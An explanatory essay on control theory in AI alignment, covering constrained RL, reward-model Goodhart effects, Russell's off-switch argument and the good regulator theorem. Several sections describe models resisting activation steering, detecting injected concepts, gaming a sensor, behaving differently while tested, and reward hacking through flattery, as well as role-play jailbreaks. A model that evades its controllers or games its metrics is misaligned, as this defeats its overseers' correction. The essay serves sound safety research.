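Their most general theorem also shows that the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters and the variables that describe its goals all converge to fixed values, along with the physical system. That may suit a regulator that holds a machine at one setting, but a developer would not want it for an assistant, which would forget the conversation if its memory always returned to the same state.

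## Whether control theory helps when the goal is hard to specify

Every controller described so far had a target that someone could write down, such as a feature strength or a classifier score, but alignment as a whole has no such target. One reader raised this objection to Millidge's essay *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, which compares alignment to steering a spacecraft. The reader argued that a controller needs a setpoint and a measurement of how far the system is from it, whereas for alignment people have only a vague idea of the setpoint and no reliable way to measure the distance. If they had both, the reader added, they would hardly need control theory, because they could change the model's weights directly, for instance by following a gradient.

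Engineers use controllers when they can't move a system to its target at once. For example, a driver can't set a car's speed directly and has to adjust the throttle. But developers can overwrite every weight of their model in one step. If this argument is right, control theory solves a problem that alignment doesn't have and doesn't help with the real one, which is specifying the goal.

### Feedback without a setpoint

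Some feedback systems settle at a stable level without having a setpoint. A tank that gains 2 litres a minute and loses a tenth of its contents a minute settles at 20 litres, because the loss grows with the level, but nobody chose 20 and nothing compares the level with a target. *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback*, a LessWrong post, describes hunger similarly. Its author is sure that feedback regulates eating but finds no clear setpoint or error signal, and points readers to research on "settling points".

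Designed systems can also work without an exact setpoint. A barrier function needs only a boundary, and training on human preferences needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better. But somebody still has to decide whether 20 litres is an acceptable level, where the boundary lies or which answer is better. A weaker form of the reader's requirement therefore still holds, which is that the designer needs some measurable way to tell better from worse.

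### Whether gradient descent would be enough

Research on safe reinforcement learning tests whether gradient descent is enough when developers do have a setpoint and a measured error. A program learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping some measured quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The usual method subtracts λ times that quantity from the reward. After each round of training, it raises λ if the quantity is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for breaking the constraint.

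Suppose that in each round the pursuit of reward raises the cost by 10 and the penalty lowers it by λ. The limit is 20, the cost starts at 26 and λ starts at 10. If each round ends by adding the cost minus 20 to λ, the cost in successive rounds is 26, 20, 14, 14, 20 and 26, and the cycle then repeats. The penalty keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest when the cost reaches the limit, and it then pushes the cost down to 14.

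*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this update as integral control and adds proportional and derivative terms. In the example, adding half the current excess to the penalty is enough to change the sequence to 23, 18.5, 17.8, 19.6, 20.9 and 20.7, before the cost settles at 20. In one of the paper's simulated robot tasks, the cost oscillated throughout training under the usual method, while PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

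These programs had a known limit, a measured cost and weights that could be changed freely, yet following the gradient still worked badly. Gradient descent, the alternative to control theory here, is itself a form of feedback control. Stooke and colleagues cite earlier work that describes basic gradient descent as integral control that drives the gradient to zero. *SPPID* (2026) treats gradient descent on a constrained problem as the controlled system and uses PID rules to set the Lagrange multipliers.

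Better control rules still need tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID versions are very sensitive to their gains, and that gains that suit one task rarely suit another. Their controller estimates the combined effect of everything the designer hasn't modelled and cancels it. It also tightens the limit gradually, starting from the current cost. The controller reduced the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent in simulated tasks.

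Other researchers have simplified the rule instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains language models with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch of answers exceeds the limit. The measured cost still switches the penalty on and off, as a thermostat switches a heater.

This reply works when violations during training matter, as they do for a robot that can break things while it learns. Such violations matter less for a language model that nobody uses until training has finished, because developers could let the cost oscillate during training and then release a version that meets the limit.

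The other reply concerns what happens after release. The weights are then fixed, so they are not corrected when an unexpected input causes an error. In tests by Lu and colleagues, three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of a set of harmful questions asked on their own, so training had worked well for those. Adding role-play instructions before the same kind of question made most answers harmful. Activation capping then prevented more than half of these harmful answers on the two models tested, without changing any weights.

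Even with fixed weights, a trained model reads the whole conversation before each answer, so unlike a fixed plan, it can respond to a disturbance if it has been trained to. Developers could also train it on role-play attacks. A controller at deployment helps when its readout detects a problem that the trained model doesn't handle. Even then, someone must have anticipated the general kind of problem. Lu and colleagues, for example, built their readout from hundreds of roles, and their attacks were requests to play a role.

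Developers can set every weight directly, but they don't know which values will produce the behaviour they want on inputs they haven't tried. If they had a perfect measure of alignment on a million test conversations, they could use gradient descent to correct the model on those conversations, but they still wouldn't know how it would behave in a new one.

### Partial targets

The objection about the missing setpoint is much harder to answer. Nobody has a setpoint for alignment, but developers have targets for parts of it, and some of these are easy to measure. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to handle complaints about food deliveries. The model could offer compensation, and a PID controller adjusted the penalty for doing so to keep the average cost within a budget.

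This works because anyone can count compensation payments and a company can choose its budget. The same system also had to satisfy customers and follow rules about empathy and good service. For those goals, Gao and colleagues relied on scores from language models, one of which played the customer. A controller could also hold such a score at a chosen value, but this would help only to the extent that the score reflects how well the system meets those goals.

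A number can also look like a moral limit when it is mainly a practical choice. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) limits the harm score to −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model. It explains that the Llama model already had a low expected harm score before this training, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. These settings are sensible for an experiment, but they reflect where each model started and are a poor guide to how much harm is acceptable.

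Activation capping takes its threshold from the range of feature strengths the model normally produces, so no one has to define good behaviour. Its users only have to prefer the model's usual character to the alternatives. If that character has a fault, capping will preserve the fault. Lu and colleagues distinguish between constructing a persona and stabilising it, and recommend work on both, though capping helps only with stabilising.

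A limit on drift from a reference model works similarly. When developers train a model on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, which serves as the reference. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the trained model's outputs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the trained and reference models, respectively, give an output. If a model can answer only yes or no, and training raises the probability of "yes" from 25 to 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.14.

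Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust the strength of the divergence penalty during training to keep divergence near a target. This is a feedback loop with an exact setpoint and a measured error. Whether the loop protects anyone depends on the reward the model pursues within the limit.

### A biased sensor and Goodhart's law

The reader who objected to Millidge's essay also warned that a controller is only as good as the feedback it receives. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 too high in the earlier system, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + 0.5, with a setpoint of 0. With an integral term, the system can settle only when the reading is 0, so the controller holds the true value at −0.3.

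More accurate control can make the result worse. If the disturbance is 0.15 instead of 0.5, proportional control with a gain of 0.5 leaves the reading at 0.3, which happens to put the true value at 0. Adding an integral term removes the remaining error from the reading but moves the true value to −0.3.

If a sensor reads 0.3 too high, an engineer can't detect the bias from its readings alone. A true value of −0.3 gives the same readings as a true value of 0 with a perfect sensor, for as long as the inputs and disturbances are the same. The engineer needs a second, independent measurement. If it shows that the true value is −0.3, raising the first sensor's setpoint to 0.3 corrects the error. For a language model, careful human review of a sample of answers could serve as the second measurement, provided that the reviewers don't share the sensor's bias.

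A constant bias is a mild case, because it never moves the true value more than 0.3 from where the controller would otherwise have put it. In control terms, Goodhart's law describes a worse case, in which the sensor's error depends on what the controller does. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

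When a goal is hard to specify, optimal control can make the problem worse. Suppose a quality score rises by 1 for each unit of real improvement in a model's answers and by 3 for each unit of flattery. To raise the score by 10 with the least energy, the controller makes each input proportional to its effect on the score. It therefore applies 1 unit of improvement and 3 of flattery, and flattery supplies 9 of the 10 points. If each unit of flattery also lowers the true quality by half a unit, quality falls by 0.5 even though the score reaches its target. A similar effect may partly explain A-LQR's gains on a truthfulness test, which came with losses in general knowledge on some models.

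A modest setpoint limits the damage. If the score has to rise by only 2, then by the same calculation the quality still falls, but by just 0.1. This is an advantage of holding a score at a chosen value over maximising it.

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a limit on drift gives better protection. They write the measured reward as the sum of the true quality and an error, and find that whether the limit helps depends on how often the error is extremely large. Suppose that one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and receives 100,000 points too many. If training makes such answers a thousand times as common, the average reward rises by about 100. But the other 999 answers in 1,000 hardly change, and the KL divergence is about 0.006, far below the 0.14 in the yes-or-no example.

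If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, there are provably models that earn an average reward as high as we like, stay as close to the reference model as we like, and are hardly better in true quality. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty for moving away from the reference model lets the model with the highest penalized reward reach any level of true quality.

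To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 while producing a divergence of 13.35. But they tested only one small and one medium-sized model, and they think real errors probably violate the reassuring theorem's assumption that error is independent of quality.

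They also discuss using a controller to hold the divergence at a fixed value. They think it likely, but don't prove, that if the errors are heavy-tailed, training would leave the model's true quality about the same as before, even with the controller holding the divergence exactly at its target. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic case, which suggests that a designer should look at the largest possible error in a readout as well as the average one.

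### Russell's criticism of fixed objectives

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces these failures to how several fields define their problems. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He finds the same approach in control theory, where designers minimise cost functions, and in economics, statistics and operations research. He thinks giving capable machines fixed objectives is a mistake, because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively.

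The criticism is old, and it also came from within the tradition that control theory shares with AI. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* illustrates it with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold ended in disaster. The article also cites Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about a machine's purpose.

Russell proposes that machines should be uncertain about the objective and learn about it from human behaviour. Suppose a robot gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop it, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 2 would gain nothing by waiting. Russell cites a more general result that a robot uncertain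 about human preferences never loses, by its own estimate, by letting people switch it off.

An engineer could describe this proposal as moving the setpoint into the hidden part of the state. The controller must estimate the setpoint from people's behavior, as a Kalman filter estimates a variable that no sensor measures. Control theory has the mathematics for such problems, so Russell's criticism applies more to a common use of the theory than to the theory itself.

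Human behaviour is also a biased sensor when a machine uses it to infer what people want. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. To correct for this, the machine needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes, and an error in that model shifts the estimated setpoint. People's preferences also change with experience, and Russell warns that a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy, which would reduce the error by moving the setpoint.

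Russell accepts fixed objectives when people can specify everything relevant that the machine can affect. A thermostat that controls only a heater meets this condition fairly well. A controller that holds one trait of a language model within a range is a less clear case, because the model's answers can affect almost anything its users do. Limiting how strongly the controller can act would reduce the harm from a badly chosen range.

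### Perrier's case for control theory

Perrier's position paper *Out of Control* argues that optimal control should be central to alignment research. Perrier says control theory could describe uncertainty explicitly and supply the formal guarantees that current methods lack. Perrier favours stochastic control, which can limit the probability of failure when an absolute guarantee is impossible.

The paper also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, each with its own measurements and controls. The table gives examples from each layer.

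| Layer | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Temperature, power use | Chip voltage and frequency |
| 2. System software | Memory use | Quotas, sandboxes |
| 3. AI framework | Size of gradients | Clipping large gradients |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Removing unimportant weights |
| 5. Training process | Loss on validation data | Choice of data, learning rate |
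| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity score | Output filters |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Faithfulness of explanations | Activation steering, model editing |
| 8. Preference and reward | Reward-model score | Training on human feedback |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rate of cooperation | Incentives, communication rules |
| 10. Societal impact | Public trust, employment | Laws, audits |

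The stack helps us ask how a failure in one layer affects the others. Ideally, each layer would give the next a guarantee it can rely on. Suppose one team shows that a readout is always within 0.2 of the true value, and another shows that its controller keeps the readout within 0.1 of the setpoint. Together, they have shown that the true value stays within 0.3 of the setpoint. Neither team needs to understand the other's methods, and if the first team can't justify its 0.2, it is clear which part of the guarantee is missing.

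In the table, the setpoint problem begins at layer 8. An engineer can look up a safe temperature for a chip, but a reward-model score is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

Perrier responds to Goodhart's law by arguing that it affects every method based on optimisation, and that robust control can allow for attempts to game a specification. The second point is right when the error has a known bound. For example, if a true value must stay below 1 and the sensor may read up to 0.3 too low, the controller can keep the reading below 0.7. But robust control takes the 0.3 as given, and a heavy-tailed error has no such bound.

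A toy model in the paper illustrates how two layers could work together. In simplified notation it is

w(k+1) = w(k) − u(k) + training noise

y(k) = c·w(k) + measurement noise

where w is the list of the model's weights, u is the change made by the training algorithm and y is a behaviour score such as toxicity. The controller pays a penalty for the distance between w and a target w*, and another for large changes. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score.

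The model assumes that the designer knows w* and c, both of which the critics say are missing. A designer who knew w* could install those weights directly, as the reader of Millidge's essay suggested. Knowing c would mean having an exact formula for how behaviour depends on the weights, which no one has for a real language model.

The mathematics also has errors. The printed rule, u = −Kw, drives the weights towards 0 instead of w*. With a single weight and equal penalties, a model that starts at its target of 5 moves to 1.9 after one step and 0.7 after two. Replacing w with w − w* in the rule corrects this.

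A more serious problem is that the filter can't determine many weights from a single score. If c = (1, 1), the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a score of 4. Noise that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, so the filter can't detect these errors, and they build up. When noise affects two or more weights independently, Perrier's equation for the filter's long-run behaviour has no solution, and the guarantee fails. If honesty depended on the difference between the two weights, it could drift without limit while the toxicity score stayed at its target.

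These errors don't refute Perrier's general position, since the model is only an illustration. But the illustration places the uncertainty in the wrong part of the system. Developers can read every weight of their model exactly and need no filter to estimate them. They don't know c, or the complicated function that takes its place in a real model. If the designer believes that c is (1, 1) but it is really (1, 0.8), weights of (2, 2) give a predicted score of 4 and a true score of 3.6. A guarantee for such a system would have to allow for that difference of 0.4, which only tests of the model's behaviour can measure.

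## When the model reacts to its controller

Tests of a language model reliably predict its behavior under control only if it behaves the same way when someone is testing or steering it. This is usually a safe assumption in textbook control theory. For example, a hill doesn't get steeper because a car has cruise control. But a language model processes the controller's corrections with the same layers that produce its answers, and it sometimes reacts to those corrections.

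### Random, worst-case and informed disturbances

Suppose a landlord sets a flat's thermostat to 20 degrees. The weather disturbs the temperature at random, and a cautious engineer would design for the worst weather on record. A tenant who prefers a cooler flat and knows how the thermostat works can disturb the temperature deliberately, by putting a lamp beside the thermostat. If the lamp raises the reading by 3 degrees, the thermostat will hold its reading at 20 and the flat at 17.

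Random disturbances don't change most of the standard results. Suppose the error is 1 before the last correction u, a disturbance w then adds to it, and the cost is (1 + u + w)² + u². If w averages 0 and doesn't depend on u, it adds the same amount to the average cost whatever the controller does, so the best correction is still −0.5. For the same reason, engineers can use the same LQR gains with or without such noise.

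Robust control designs for the worst disturbance within some limit, and one way to find it is to treat the disturbance as an opponent in a game. The opponent sees u, then chooses w to maximize the cost minus a penalty of 2w². Against a correction of −0.5 it picks w = 0.5, which brings the final error back to 1. The controller's best choice is now −0.67, which holds the final error to 0.67. With no disturbance, however, this stronger correction gives a cost of 0.56 instead of 0.50. If the penalty were below w², the opponent could drive the cost up without limit.

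A bound that covers every allowed disturbance also covers an opponent that knows the controller's equations. In the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k), with d between −0.1 and 0.1, a state that starts at 0 never gets more than 0.2 away from 0. If d is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the state is typically about 0.12 from 0. An opponent can't push it past 0.2 either, but can get it as close to 0.2 as it likes by choosing d = 0.1 at every step.

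A system's knowledge of its controller matters when the system can use it to affect something the bound doesn't cover. The lamp works because the engineer set limits for the weather but not for the sensor. A system could also behave differently while engineers are fitting their model of it, so that they calculate the wrong gains. Or it could stay just short of the threshold at which the controller starts to act. Guarantees based on sampling are the most vulnerable, because they assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the tests.

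### Recovery from steering

The clearest evidence that a model can work against steering comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday matters, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They found directions for these topics with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. They then added one feature's direction at every token. Another language model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. The steering was strong enough to bring the average score of a first attempt down to about 30.

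In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, all smaller, improved in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 trials without steering contained a restart. Recovery was most common at moderate strengths, and stronger steering produced repetitive text. The count excludes answers that drift back to the topic without an explicit statement of the change.

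Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, without the model detecting the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues had a model continue the openings of its own steered answers with the steering off. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in a matched test with steering on. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded with steering off, compared with about half with steering on.

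The model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain. With steering on and no text to build on, continuations scored 8.7 on a separate scale. They scored 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. The evidence for the other half is weaker than it looks, because their definition counts an episode only if the answer improved. This means the restarted answers were selected for success, while the answers they were compared with were not.

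Some internal features contribute to the model's recovery. The researchers found 26 that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, and switching them off lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Switching off randomly chosen features with similar activity didn't lower it.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect. Restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Fine-tuning worked less well. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction, and it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. They did not train it with steering switched on, which might have worked better.

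They warn that the same tendency that could protect a model from attacks on its activations could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer, since the model can't distinguish between the two. They steered only towards irrelevant topics, so how often this happens with safety steering is unknown. A feedback controller might not detect the problem. In these experiments the added vector kept raising the feature's activation at the steered layer, so a readout there could have stayed high after the text had returned to the question.

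Models may also resist steering without any monitoring. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* compares a model's layers to a dead trout, whose shape can carry it upstream in turbulent water. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, later layers gradually moved them towards the pattern of natural ones. This passive correction could explain why steered text stays coherent, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model writes "wait" and starts again.

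### Whether models notice an injected concept

In October 2025, Anthropic published the first large test of whether models notice such changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make the injected vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words.

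Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, reported an injection and then correctly named the injected word about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

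Failures were more common, and some were odd. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Detection also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. This lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody tells a model that it may be steered.

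Other researchers have since repeated the test on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used two very large models and 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how a smaller model detects injections, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also process images. The table shows how often the models reported an injection and how often they named the concept.

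| Model | Study | Reported an injection | Named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, depending on layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, depending on layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 64% | 24% | 7% |
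| Qwen3-VL-8B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 61% | 3% | 0% |

The models were much better at detecting that something had changed than at identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 wrong guesses from Qwen3-235B, and three quarters of them were "apple". They conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then makes up its content.

The rise from 11 to 64 per cent in Gemma3-27B suggests that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. Prompting can also raise detection rates. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A low score on the basic test is therefore poor evidence that a model can't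 detect steering.

Yes-or-no questions can mislead in the other direction. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that an injection also makes small models more likely to answer yes to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Qwen3-235B showed little of this general bias, but at one setting it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands.

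Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* by asking models where the injection was. They changed the activation at one of ten tokens, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". Three small models chose the right token in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, whereas guessing among the ten would be right 10 per cent of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models weren't simply responding to the size of the change.

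Whether this counts as introspection is disputed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to the activations. Models often reported these as injections too, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when both were listed as possible answers. They argue that the models may only detect that something is unusual. The dispute matters less for control than for philosophy, because a general sense that something is unusual would be enough to make a model's behaviour depend on whether somebody is steering it.

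### Detection, resistance and intent

Noticing steering doesn't give a model the ability to resist it. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect injected steering vectors. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of the injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms. But a detector trained on difference-of-means vectors missed nearly all vectors that pointed in very different directions, even if they came from the same concepts.

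Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and every one was easier to steer after the detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the steering's success rate rose from 14 to 40 per cent. This is partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as a success, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. The training also weakened the models' safeguards. One model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent.

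None of these experiments shows that a model opposes its controller. A system can correct a disturbance without opposing its source, as a thermostat does when an open window cools the room. Llama-3.3-70B returned to the question it had been asked, as it did when it read the same off-topic text without steering. In the detection experiments, the researchers asked about injections, so a correct report was a good answer to their question.

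To show intent, researchers would need evidence that the reaction depends on what the model represents about the controller. They could test this by applying the same push each time and varying only the prompt's description of who is steering the model and why. If the model recovered often when the steering threatened one of its goals and rarely when it didn't, a general tendency to return to the topic would no longer explain the results. The studies above didn't include this comparison. Their results are also weak evidence about the newest models, which may be better at detecting steering.

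### Whether a simple controller can govern a capable system

Even without intent, a capable model might do things that its controller can't follow. Millidge is optimistic, arguing that controllers are often much simpler than the systems they control. He points out that a PID rule can govern a process that would take far more computing power to simulate, and that hunger and thirst steer complex animals quite successfully with simple feedback. He concludes that controlling superintelligent systems with relatively "dumb" ones is far from impossible.

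The engineering examples support the first part of this argument better than the second, because a chemical plant doesn't learn how its controller works. The hunger example is closer, but it gives evidence both for and against the argument. People have learned enough about their own appetites to make sweeteners, which taste like sugar but provide little of its energy.

Two results from cybernetics seem to contradict Millidge more directly. The first is the law of requisite variety, named by the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In this example, a regulator sees which of four disturbances has occurred and picks one of two responses. The letters are the outcomes.

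| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

The regulator does best by choosing responses 1, 2, 1 and 2, which leaves two outcomes, a and c. No table of this kind allows a single outcome. With four disturbances and two responses, the regulator must use some response at least twice, and under the law's assumptions the same response to different disturbances always gives different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

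A thermostat avoids this limit in two ways. First, it has only two responses at any moment, but if it can change its response once a minute, it has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences in an hour. Second, the assumption often fails. If the landlord cares only whether the flat is between 19 and 21 degrees, many kinds of weather lead to the same outcome under the same response, so they no longer count as different disturbances.

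The law therefore requires a controller to have enough responses for the differences that affect the outcome of interest, not for everything a language model can do. An off switch is an extreme case, since its one response leads to no output whatever the disturbance. That outcome is safe but useless, and a controller that has to prevent harm while leaving useful answers alone needs to make many more distinctions.

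### The good regulator theorem

The second result is the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a simple controller could never regulate a complex AI well.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than their paper's title. The state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and the best regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. Suppose a regulator in some state chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes, and these outcomes occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time overall. Their entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator picks the first response more often and the split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. A regulator that randomises in this way therefore can't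 be optimal. Once any randomness between responses with the same outcome is also removed, each state leads to exactly one response. Conant and Ashby call this function from states to responses a model.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post, says that the paper has over 1,700 citations and makes misleading claims. In the more detailed *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth objects that under the paper's definition of a model, a regulator that just copies its input counts as a model of a complicated system. So does a heater stuck at full power, since a constant is also a function. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly. The theorem uses entropy to measure success by how predictable the outcome is, so a flat that is always at 5 degrees scores as well as one that is always at 20. Wentworth regards the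 use of entropy more as a choice than a flaw.

His repair adds a memory. The regulator first receives some information and stores a summary of it. Later it learns which task it faces, and must then act using only the summary and the new information. Wentworth proves that the summary must amount to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system if four conditions hold:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
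- information arrives at different times, so some of it has to be stored;
- storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can;
- the later tasks vary so much that any difference in the probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them.

An ordinary thermostat meets almost none of these conditions. It compares the present reading with the setpoint, so it doesn't need to store anything. If it received a forecast in the evening and had to drain the pipes in the morning if the chance of frost was above 50 per cent, it would need to store only a yes or a no. If it might instead have to make any of a hundred decisions, each with a different threshold, it would need to store the chance of frost much more precisely. With a threshold at every possible value, it would need to store the exact chance.

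A controller that holds one feature of a language model above a threshold is like the ordinary thermostat. A controller that must keep a long conversation safe is closer to Wentworth's case, because an early message may matter later in ways nobody can foresee. But his theorem applies only to the best possible regulator with the smallest possible memory, so a simpler controller may be good enough, and a worse one may store more information than it needs.

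*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have built many artificial agents that do their tasks with apparently no model inside, but shows that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. This interpretation doesn't reveal how complicated the agent's machinery has to be.

Conant and Ashby also compare two ways to regulate. A thermostat responds to errors, so the flat must cool before the heating comes on. A cow has a similar reflex for its blood temperature, but its skin also senses cold air, so it can produce more heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it always leaves some variation. Activation capping regulates by error in this sense, while Karnik and Bansal's method, which predicts offensive text before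 it appears, is closer to the cow's response to cold air.

Their proof assumes that the system's states occur with fixed or slowly changing probabilities. The tenant with the lamp breaks this assumption, because the tenant's behavior depends on which thermostat the landlord installs. A cleverer thermostat might not help much, but a locked cover would, since it keeps the tenant away from the sensor. A readout inside a language model is hard to protect this way, because the model's own layers compute the numbers the readout measures. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it.

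## Feedback across training and successive models

Training changes a model's weights, while a controller that acts on activations does not. Some training methods already contain a feedback controller, with a setpoint, a measured error and an update rule. Control theory may also apply on a longer timescale, when each AI model helps build the next and developers correct it before it does.

### Human feedback as a training loop

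In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. People read four outputs for the same text and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, so it could score any output. The training algorithm then repeatedly had GPT-2 write new texts, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted GPT-2's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely, for 2 million texts in total.

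The reward model is the sensor in this loop. Each update depends on how every weight affects the loss, which the algorithm calculates by backpropagation. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues trace backpropagation to ideas that researchers have linked to optimal control since the 1980s. Like the LQR recursion, it runs backwards, starting at the last layer.

If a network's first layer multiplies its input by 2 and its second layer multiplies the result by 3, an input of 1 gives 6. The desired output is 5, so the error is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is 2 for the second weight (the error times that layer's input) and 3 for the first (the error times the second weight). With a learning rate of 0.05, one update changes the weights to 1.85 and 2.9, and the output falls to about 5.37.

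The reward model learned from the original GPT-2's texts, so its scores may be wrong for the different texts that the trained model writes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore tried recalibrating this sensor during training, collecting human choices on the newest outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times. If the labels fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up. People preferred the Reddit summaries from the model trained with recalibration 71 per cent of the time, but recalibration made no difference for positive continuations.

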